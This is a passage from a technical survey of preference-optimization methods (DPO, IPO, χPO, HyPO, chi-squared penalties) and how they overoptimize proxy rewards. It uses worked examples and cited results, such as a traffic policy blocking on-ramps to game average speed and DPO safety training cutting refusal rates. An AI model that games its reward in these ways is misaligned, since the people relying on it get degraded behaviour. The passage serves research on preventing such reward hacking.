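Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the term β log Z(x), which cancels:

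P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log [π*(a) / π_ref(a)] − β log [π*(b) / π_ref(b)])

What remains is the probability that two language models give to two recorded responses. DPO puts the model in training in place of π* and minimizes the average of

−log σ(β·g), where g = log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

The gap g measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses away from the reference model's odds. It is 0 at the start of training, when the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

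The DPO loss is the ordinary reward model loss with β log(π/π_ref) as the score. Every policy therefore implies a reward for every response, and the policy is exactly optimal for that reward under the KL penalty. This equivalence with RLHF doesn't guarantee a good policy, because even a terrible policy is optimal for the reward it implies.

β sets how far the policy must move to fit the labels. To predict that people prefer one response ten times out of eleven, β·g must equal log 10, or 2.3. At β = 1 the policy multiplies the reference's odds by 10, and at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 10^10. If all the labels for a pair agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and no finite gap minimizes it at any β. In RLHF, by contrast, the reward model's scores are fixed during policy training, so the penalty eventually balances the gain.

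### One comparison and three possible responses

Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred A to B, and β is 1. The table shows two policies with the same loss.

| | A | B | C | Loss | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Near policy | 0.833 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.31 |
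| Far policy | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.940 | 0.095 | 1.96 |

Under both policies, the ratio of A's probability to B's is ten times what it is under the reference. The near policy moves probability from B to A. The far policy almost always outputs C, which does not appear in the data, and outputs A one-ninth as often as the reference does. Policies with this loss can have a KL divergence anywhere from 0.30 to almost 2.3 nats. If the reference gave C a probability of one in a million, the upper end would be 13.8 nats.

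More labels on the same pair would not rule out the far policy. If ten of eleven people preferred A, both policies would minimize the loss exactly. The far policy implies that C is worth 4.4 points more than A, and no comparison contradicts that. A separate reward model trained on this comparison could also give C any score. In both methods, the score of C depends on how the network generalizes from A and B.

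If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, ending at probabilities of 0.875, 0.070 and 0.055. Training would not move towards the far policy, even though the loss allows it. A language model, however, uses the same weights for every response, so training on A and B also changes C's score.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

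Several researchers had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen in a setting almost as simple as the example. In each run, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt that asks whether it agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

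| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely.

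A language model turns the text so far into a vector and scores each possible next token by how well that vector lines up with the token's own vector. Training on a preference pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may line up better with some other token's vector.

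A one-dimensional version reproduces the far policy. "Never", "No" and "Yes" are at −2, −1 and +1 on a line, and the text's vector is a single number h, which adds h times a token's position to that token's score. At h = 0, the model gives "No" a probability of 0.5, "Never" 0.4 and "Yes" 0.1. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" raises h, because "No" has the higher position. But raising h lowers the scores of both those tokens and raises the score of "Yes". When h reaches 2.3, the loss is 0.095, as in the example, and the model says "Yes" 95% of the time.

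For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. They sum the model's hidden vectors over the preferred response to get P and over the rejected response to get R, then compute P·R − P·P. On subsets of two public datasets, training on pairs with higher scores produced more displacement, while training on pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more likely. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement.

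They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model preferred refusals. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the models learned mostly from small differences between two refusals. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss also prevented it but raised the refusal rate less.

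Each model generated its own preference pairs, so the reference and the behavior policy were the same, and a mismatch between them can't explain the result. A KL penalty on the policy's own responses wouldn't necessarily have prevented it either. The Llama model already complied with about a quarter of the requests. Raising that share to two-thirds can require a KL divergence of as little as 0.37 nats, because compliance is already fairly common under the reference.

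### What the theory requires of the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that DPO can produce every policy that RLHF (a reward model followed by PPO) can produce, and some others. Their example of a policy that only DPO can produce resembles the far policy. The reference gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third, and the preference data rank the first above the second. A policy that gives the third response 90% of the time and never gives the second still minimizes the DPO loss. RLHF can't produce this policy because its optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a factor based on the reward, so a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero.

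The proof that DPO's set is larger depends on that zero probability, but a language model gives every string a nonzero probability. If there are no zeros and the reward model's scores are unbounded, the two sets are the same, because any policy is optimal for its own implied reward. In practice, the methods therefore differ in which rewards they tend to learn and how extreme those rewards can be.

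*The Importance of Online Data*, a 2024 paper by Song, Swamy and colleagues, shows that a DPO policy can be arbitrarily bad even when DPO's implied reward is nearly right, on average, for responses that the reference writes. In its example, the reference writes only two of three possible responses. Suppose the implied reward is 0.05 points too low for each of those two, and β is 0.1. The policy then gives each of them e^(−0.05/0.1), or about 0.61, times its correct probability. The remaining 39% goes to the third response, which the reference never writes, so the KL divergence is infinite.

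For RLHF, they assume that the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, since developers commonly clip or normalize them. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then at most 2R′/β. The optimal policy must score at least as high on the penalized objective as the reference, whose penalty is zero, so the penalty β·KL can't exceed the gain in reward, which is at most 2R′.

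In the three-response example, suppose a reward model's scores can differ by at most 4 points. To fit the label, it must score A 2.3 points above B, so it can score C at most 1.7 points above A. The optimal policy then gives C at most half the time, compared with 94% for the far policy. Bounded scores reduce the damage, but with R′ = 3 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is still 60 nats, far more than most developers would accept.

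Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs the reference to cover every possible policy, while RLHF needs it to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of it. They acknowledge that the second condition can also be demanding, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still make a few responses far more likely than the reference does.

Complete coverage would make DPO accurate, but it would not keep the policy close to the recorded responses. When one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, as in the Olmo 3 pairs that Blank and colleagues studied in 2026, the reward that best fits the labels is log(p_C/p_R). With unlimited data, the DPO policy is then proportional to

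π_ref(y) · [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]^(1/β)

If the preferred writer is twice as likely as the rejected writer to produce a response, this formula multiplies that response's weight by 1,024 at β = 0.1. The policy therefore exaggerates the difference between the two writers and may not resemble either of them.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether direct methods also show the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues found for RLHF. They compared DPO with IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with (β·g − 1)², and SLiC, which replaces it with the larger of 0 and 1 − β·g. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries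 of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with weak regularization did best after training on only a quarter of the data and got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so individual comparisons are uncertain, but the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes. It also appeared when DPO and SLiC were used with a different model, Gemma2-2b, on dialogue data.

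Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in the distance d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. These results therefore can't show whether DPO declines more like reinforcement learning or more like best-of-n.

Smaller models overoptimized sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO generally kept the KL divergence lower than DPO and SLiC did at the same β. Its loss rises again when the gap exceeds 1/β, so training narrows a gap that has grown too wide. SLiC stops widening the gap at that point but does not narrow it, and it overoptimized about as much as DPO, so the narrowing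 may be what helps IPO. IPO still trains only on recorded pairs, so it would also leave C's probability undetermined in the three-response example.

Among models of the same size, the implied reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had almost no relation to the win rate. The near and far policies show how this can happen, since both rank A above B with the same confidence. Accuracy on recorded pairs therefore seems to be a much poorer guide for direct methods than Gao and colleagues suspected it was for separate reward models.

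A fall in the probability of preferred responses does not by itself mean that training has failed. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble samples from the reference. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so almost any movement away from the reference lowers it. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate first rose and then fell as this average dropped. Song and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that DPO can make the best response more likely even if it is not in the data, while making every response in the data less likely. Since almost all good responses are missing from the data, a policy has to move probability to responses outside the data to improve, but it gets worse if it moves probability to bad ones.

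Rafailov and colleagues built a decision tree with three choices at each step, trained a small network to follow three paths through it, and then trained the network on one comparison between two of those paths. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, a large share of the probability moved to a few paths that the data did not contain. The same happened at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Results varied between repeated DPO runs, as one would expect if the loss has many equally good solutions.

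### Does sampling during training help?

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on a dataset of safety comparisons, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on a different set of instructions. The table shows how often the responses were safe and how helpful they were compared with those of an earlier public model.

| Method | Safe responses | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
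| Before preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after supervised training on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO on the model's own responses, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

DPO improved when the reference model was moved closer to the responses in its training data. When the model wrote the training responses and a reward model labeled them, DPO matched PPO on safety but remained less helpful. These results support the view that DPO suffers from a mismatch between the model and its data.

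The gap was larger on competitive programming. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of test problems after supervised training. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved 0% and wrote many meaningless fragments. Iterated DPO reached 3.2% and PPO reached 22.4%. Automatic tests had labeled the programs, so label noise is an unlikely cause. PPO's success depended on tuning. On another programming benchmark, PPO with small batches and without two other adjustments cut the pass rate on easy problems from 38.6% to 18.0%.

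PPO and DPO differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the missing KL term. Song and colleagues tested that effect more directly with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on responses the model writes during training. These responses need no labels or reward model. The table shows results for summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge.

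| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL (nats) | HyPO KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

On a benchmark of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered a Llama-3-8B model's average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On summarization, HyPO did worse than published PPO results. The explicit penalty reduced drift and improved quality at the settings tested, but this does not show that HyPO beats DPO at the same KL divergence, because a larger β or earlier stopping might also have helped DPO.

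### Reweighting the recorded pairs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, looked for a way to keep the KL penalty without sampling. They cite experiments by Tang and colleagues (2024), who found that direct methods overoptimize more when trained on old data than on fresh samples, and that the coverage and quality of the old data couldn't convincingly explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the regularization explains it instead.

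When the gap g is small, the DPO loss is approximately

0.693 − β·g/2 + β²·g²/8

The middle term rewards the model for favoring the preferred response, and the last term pulls the gap back towards zero. If the pairs come from the current policy, the last term has the same gradient as a reverse KL penalty, up to a constant. DPO's pairs are fixed, so the last term acts like a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the model that wrote the pairs. In a test with four possible actions, Nguyen and colleagues found that the last term's gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient when β was large. As β shrank, the two directions diverged until they were partly opposed.

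Nguyen and colleagues' correction multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the pair's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference, the same weight Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used to retrain reward models. The correction caps this weight so that a few pairs don't dominate, though the printed formula takes a maximum where the description requires a minimum. With the weights, the squared term's gradient stayed close to the KL gradient at every β in the four-action test.

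They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and score the results. At weak regularization (β = 0.01), most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data and then declined. The weighted version did not decline and settled at about 30 nats. The gains on dialogue data were smaller. GPT-4 chose the weighted version's answers over the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the weighted version scored 6.33% and DPO scored 5.81%, but a chi-squared variant of DPO scored 6.85%.

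Nguyen and colleagues describe the weighting as an implicit support constraint that acts like early stopping. As training lowers the probability of the recorded responses, their weights shrink and the updates fade. In the three-response example, the only pair has a weight of 0.28 under the near policy and 0.0012 under the far policy. If a model reached the far policy, training would almost stop, with the probability of C still at 94%. The weighting can prevent further drift, but it can't undo drift towards a response that the data don't contain.

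### A closer match to offline reinforcement learning?

DPO on recorded pairs is closer to offline reinforcement learning (RL) than RLHF is, because it learns from a fixed dataset and generates no new responses, even for a reward model to score. Nguyen and colleagues compare DPO's overoptimization to the distribution shift in offline RL.

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO also bootstraps. They treat each token as an action and interpret the model's token scores as long-run values divided by β. The value of an unfinished response then follows the backup that Jaques and colleagues used for dialogue, which sums over every possible next token, including tokens that appear in no recorded response. As β shrinks, this value approaches the value of the highest-valued next token, which would explain why weak regularization leads to more overoptimization.

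This description is correct, but it doesn't mean that DPO has the compounding errors of offline Q-learning. DPO's loss depends only on the log-probability ratio of each whole response, and when we add up that ratio token by token, the values of the unfinished responses cancel. In both methods, though, actions missing from the data affect the outcome, and there is no data to correct them.

They differ more in how they regularize. Offline methods such as BRAC compare the learned policy with the behavior policy on actions the learned policy would take in recorded states. The comparison needs only the two policies' probabilities, so those actions don't have to be tried in the world. DPO omits this step and evaluates the policy only on recorded responses. HyPO restores it, but the model then has to generate text during training, which DPO was designed to avoid.

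## Can the penalty be aimed at uncertainty about the reward?

A KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses, which DPO lacks, still has a weakness, because it grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref. Making a response ten times more likely raises its penalty by 2.3β points, whether the reference model produces it once in ten samples or once in a billion. If the reference model also generated the responses compared in the reward model's training data, that data contains about a hundred million times fewer examples of the rarer kind.

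In the four-response example, the policy at β = 2 gives the badly overrated response 72 times as often as the reference does. The KL divergence multiplies that response's probability under the policy by the logarithm of 72 and comes to 0.28 nats, while the chi-squared divergence, Σπ²/π_ref − 1, multiplies it by 72 and comes to about 5.2.

### Replacing the logarithm with the ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a chi-squared penalty for language models. In its simplest form, the policy maximizes

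E_π[r(x, y)] − β · C, where C = E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

C is the coverage coefficient with the reference as the behavior policy, so it differs from the chi-squared divergence only by a constant.

Moving a little probability to response y adds r(y) to the first term and 2β · π(y)/π_ref(y) to the penalty. At the optimum, the difference between the two is the same number c for every response that the policy uses, so

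π*(y) / π_ref(y) = (r(y) − c) / (2β), or 0 where this is negative

The ratio grows exponentially with the reward under a KL penalty, but linearly under the chi-squared penalty. At β = 1, a 10-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by 22,000 under the KL penalty, but adds only 5 to the ratio under the chi-squared penalty.

The table shows both penalties applied to the four responses. For each penalty, it includes a β close to the value that gives the highest gold reward.

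| Penalty | β | Probability of the overrated response | KL (nats) | C | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 4.7 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| KL | 2 | 0.072 | 0.28 | 6.2 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Chi-squared | 0.155 | 0.029 | 1.22 | 4.0 | 2.23 | 1.79 |
| Chi-squared | 0.025 | 0.163 | 1.69 | 28.8 | 3.30 | 0.86 |

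With the KL penalty, the gold reward never rises much above the reference's 1.195, because any β small enough to favor the good second response also favors the overrated one. The best chi-squared policy moves 1.2 nats from the reference and reaches a gold reward of 1.79, whereas the policy with the highest proxy reward under a 1.2-nat KL limit had a gold reward of −0.15. A chi-squared penalty can still be too weak, as the last row shows. The example also favors the chi-squared penalty, because the whole error is on one very rare response. If the reward model overrated a common response, C would rise very little as the policy moved towards it.

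A more general reason to prefer the ratio is that the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the average overestimate depends only on C and the reward model's average squared error on familiar responses. Training on comparisons lowers that error.

The KL divergence has a corresponding inequality, which *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses. For any λ > 0,

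average error under π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref(e^(λ · error))]

For the policy at β = 2, the inequality with C limits the overestimate to 1.18 points and the one with KL limits it to 1.22. The true overestimate is 1.08. But the KL inequality depends on the average of e^(λ · error), which can be huge even when the average squared error is small. An error of 100 points on one response in 100 million adds 0.0001 to the average squared error but about 10^35 to the average of e^error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the exponential average is infinite, and limiting the KL doesn't limit the overestimate.

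### Competing only with policies that the data cover

Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared penalty to prove a guarantee that the KL penalty can't match. A simplified version of the argument has four steps. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses, P the policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus β·C, and Q any other policy a developer would be glad to have.

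1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gold(P) is at least proxy(P) − ε√C(P).
2. P has the best penalized score, so proxy(P) is at least proxy(Q) − β·C(Q) + β·C(P).
3. Putting the two together leaves the term β·C(P) − ε√C(P), which is never below −ε²/(4β), however large C(P) is.
4. The same inequality applied to Q says that proxy(Q) is at least gold(Q) − ε√C(Q).

The result is

gold(Q) − gold(P) ≤ ε√C(Q) + β·C(Q) + ε²/(4β)

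The right side no longer depends on the coverage of P. The data may cover P badly, but the penalty on P offsets the extra error. The best β is ε/(2√C(Q)), which makes the right side 2ε√C(Q). The third step fails with a KL penalty, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and a very large C.

In the four-response example, ε is 0.47, and the policy that always gives the second response has a C of 3.3. The formula gives a β of 0.13 and a lower bound of 0.27 on the gold reward. The policy at that β has a gold reward of 1.76.

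The full theorem replaces ε with a term that shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows, so the shortfall against Q is proportional to √(C(Q)/n). For methods such as DPO, the corresponding limit depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible answers. Half the time, the reference gives a safe answer worth 0.5. It gives two rare answers with probability 1/(2n) each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Otherwise, it gives a common answer worth 0. With probability at least 6%, neither rare answer appears in any of the n comparisons, so a learner can't tell which of the two is good.

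Suppose n is 1,000 and the learner guesses wrong. At β = 0.072, the KL-penalized policy gives the safe answer half the time and the worthless rare answer the other half. Increasing β to about 0.145 raises the safe answer's share to 94%, but increasing it further only adds more of the common worthless answer. A chi-squared penalty with β = 0.032 gives the safe answer 99.5% of the time. In a slightly larger version of this example, Huang and colleagues prove that the KL-penalized policy's loss shrinks only as 1/log n even with the best β, while the chi-squared policy's shrinks as 1/√n.

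The guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, which is untrue of most public preference data. It also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with gold rewards between 0 and some maximum R, and that the network can represent the best penalized policy. The limit contains a factor of e^(2R), or about 3,000 when R is 4, which Huang and colleagues regard as unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry model. They don't know how to choose the best β from data, because the best value depends on the coverage of the unknown Q. They prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind when preferences can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

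A bigger problem for language models is the size of C, which is at least e^KL. The summarizer that Nguyen and colleagues trained with reweighted pairs settled about 30 nats from its reference without losing quality. Its C was therefore at least 10^13, so the theorem would require trillions of comparisons to guarantee anything about such a policy. Reward models evidently generalize between similar responses, while C treats every response as separate. The penalty is cautious for the same reason. Huang and colleagues' analysis implies that the best policy makes no response more than roughly 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does. With R = 4 and β = 0.05, that is about 80 times, which keeps the policy within about 4.4 nats of its reference.

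### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues wanted to apply the chi-squared penalty without a separate reward model, as DPO does with the KL penalty. DPO works because the best policy's probabilities reveal the reward of every response. Under a pure chi-squared penalty they don't, since the best policy gives zero probability to many low-scoring responses, whose rewards could be anything below c. Huang and colleagues therefore keep a KL penalty alongside the chi-squared one, which makes every probability positive again. Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), with

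β · [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) + log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

and limits how far apart the scores of two responses can be. The rest of the DPO loss is unchanged.

With β = 1, if a response should score 10 points more than one whose probability has not changed, DPO has to make it 22,000 times as likely as under the reference, while χPO has to make it only 8.8 times as likely. When a response becomes much less likely than under the reference, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to zero and the methods behave almost identically, so χPO mainly restrains increases in probability.

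Huang and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
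| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Unlike DPO, χPO did not collapse at the smaller β. The best results for the two methods are nearly the same, though, and the standard errors at that setting are 1.3 and 2.1 points. Here χPO better tolerates a bad choice of β or too much training, although at β = 0.05 it also got worse with four passes. Huang and colleagues describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but these win rates cover only a factor of ten.

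At the same β, χPO also has a stronger penalty than DPO because it adds a chi-squared term to the KL term, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference. A comparison at equal KL divergence, or with each method stopped at its best point, would show whether the ratio has any effect that DPO couldn't get from a larger β or earlier stopping. Huang and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and they call their experiments preliminary.

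### Does a supervised loss do the same job?

A simpler remedy adds to the DPO loss a supervised loss that trains the model to imitate a set of good responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, claim to prove that this addition limits overoptimization.

Liu and colleagues start from a pessimistic rule. An imaginary adversary chooses a reward function that balances fitting the recorded comparisons against making the policy's average reward low. The developer picks the policy that does best against this adversary. If the comparisons contain nothing about a response, the adversary can give it a low score without fitting them any worse, so the developer gains nothing by picking a policy that favors it. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the chosen policy does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover.

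Nobody can run this contest directly on a language model. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the order, so that the adversary chooses first and the policy responds. The best response to a fixed reward r under a KL penalty is the familiar π*, with a penalized value of β log Z. The adversary now minimizes the misfit to the comparisons plus a weight w times

β log Z − E_ref[r]

Substituting r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, the formula from which DPO is derived, turns this into β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*). The objective is then the DPO loss plus a forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference's responses. Apart from a constant, this penalty is the loss for training the model to imitate the reference. In practice, Liu and colleagues also allow the preferred responses in the dataset as the text to imitate.

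In the example with responses A, B and C, the near and far policies had the same DPO loss, but they differ in the supervised loss for imitating A, the preferred response. That loss is 0.18 under the near policy and 2.9 under the far policy, which almost always outputs C. Changing β can't separate the policies like this. Liu and colleagues point out that in DPO, β only rescales the gradient from each pair, while the supervised loss also changes the gradient's direction. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with two published recipes for the Zephyr chat models and found that adding the supervised loss improved on DPO alone.

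Huang and colleagues found a gap between the theory and the practical loss. Swapping the order of the two choices leaves the outcome unchanged only if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its functions. The set of functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent isn't convex. Liu and colleagues' proof holds for the original contest with any set of reward functions, but it holds for the practical loss only if the set is convex.

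The method can fail on the prompt with a safe answer and two rare ones. Suppose the network can represent only two reward functions, each of which gives 1 to a different rare answer and 0 to the other. If neither rare answer is in the data, both functions fit the comparisons equally well. The supervised loss can't separate them either, because the reference gives the two rare answers equal probability. The method may therefore choose the wrong function and produce a policy that often gives the worthless rare answer. The average of the two functions would score each rare answer at 0.5, the same as the safe one. If the network could also represent this average, the adversary would prefer it, and the policy would not increase its reward by favoring either rare answer.

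Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with a supervised loss has no general guarantee, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that it is insufficient to mitigate overoptimization. Their counterexample uses a set of only two reward functions, a tie that the method breaks the wrong way, and an event with a probability of at least 6%. The set of functions a large network can represent is not convex, but it includes a great many functions between any two, and nobody has shown how often training fails for this reason. Their experiments compare χPO only with plain DPO, so they don't show whether the supervised loss does worse in practice.

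### A correlation that breaks under optimization

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at the chi-squared divergence by first defining a proxy reward. They call a reward a proxy only if it has a positive correlation ρ with the gold reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. This excludes rewards such as the negative of the gold reward, which lowers quality when optimized but was never a reasonable proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less gold reward than the base policy does.

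Their example is a simulated highway where a few self-driving cars can influence the rest of the traffic. When people drive normally, average speed is a good proxy for short travel times. But a policy that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway go faster while those waiting to enter never arrive.

Their main theorem takes a few lines to derive. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then ρ times the gold reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the gold reward and has a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of that error by at most √χ², the square root of its chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Therefore

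gain in gold reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)] / ρ

A developer needs a stronger penalty as the correlation weakens. If training makes the right side positive, the gold reward has improved, even though nobody has measured it on the new policy.

In the four-response example, ρ is 0.73. For the chi-squared policy at β = 0.155, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.32 points of gold reward, and the true gain is 0.60. For the KL-penalized policy at β = 2, the formula guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.31, and the true loss is 0.28.

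A developer can estimate ρ by having people judge a sample of the base policy's responses, but the sample can miss the errors that matter. The proxy and gold rewards agree exactly on the three common responses, and a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing the fourth. If it does, the measured correlation would be perfect, and the theorem would give a penalty of zero.

The theorem concerns the states that a policy visits as well as its actions. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. The policy can choose nearly the same dose as the base policy at every moment and still let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range, because small reductions add up. A penalty on differences between actions stays small in this case. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalized differences in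 the visited states and actions, which they estimated with an extra network trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart. The table shows the median gold reward over five seeds at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin | Toy gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
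| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

On the insulin task, nearly all the improvement came from including the visited states, and the choice of divergence mattered little. The chi-squared penalty did much better than KL only in the gridworld. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared visited states without actions, KL did slightly better than chi-squared on the pandemic task.

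Laidlaw and colleagues' language model experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold reward. When a model writes a single reply, penalizing visited states is equivalent to penalizing responses, so the experiment compared only the choice of divergence. The base policy scored 16.37, and optimizing without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The KL penalty reached 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, and the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, and using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them. They expect visited states to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

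Laidlaw and colleagues describe the resemblance between their method and offline reinforcement learning as superficial. Offline learners lack data about some actions, whereas a proxy reward is itself wrong, and more data from the base policy would not correct it. The mathematics is nearly the same, since both arguments multiply an average squared error by a measure of coverage. However, the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate in Huang and colleagues' analysis, while the correlation is fixed in Laidlaw and colleagues' analysis. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and applies robust optimization, which optimizes for the worst case among several possible rewards.

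### Asking several reward models

Both divergences depend only on the policy and the reference, so they give the same penalty to a response that the reward model scores accurately and an equally rare one that it scores inaccurately. An ensemble is meant to distinguish the two. The developer trains several reward models and either averages their scores or subtracts a penalty where they disagree. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues studied ensembles for RLHF, and Zhai and colleagues penalized disagreement among many small add-ons to one network, which take less compute than full copies.

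Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Errors shared by the members would explain this. Suppose each model's error on a response is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, both with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging four models reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.25, and averaging more cannot bring it below 1. The members' disagreement reflects only the independent part, so penalizing it does not reduce the shared error. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share a bias such as the preference for long answers that Singhal and colleagues measured, and they would then all score a padded answer highly.

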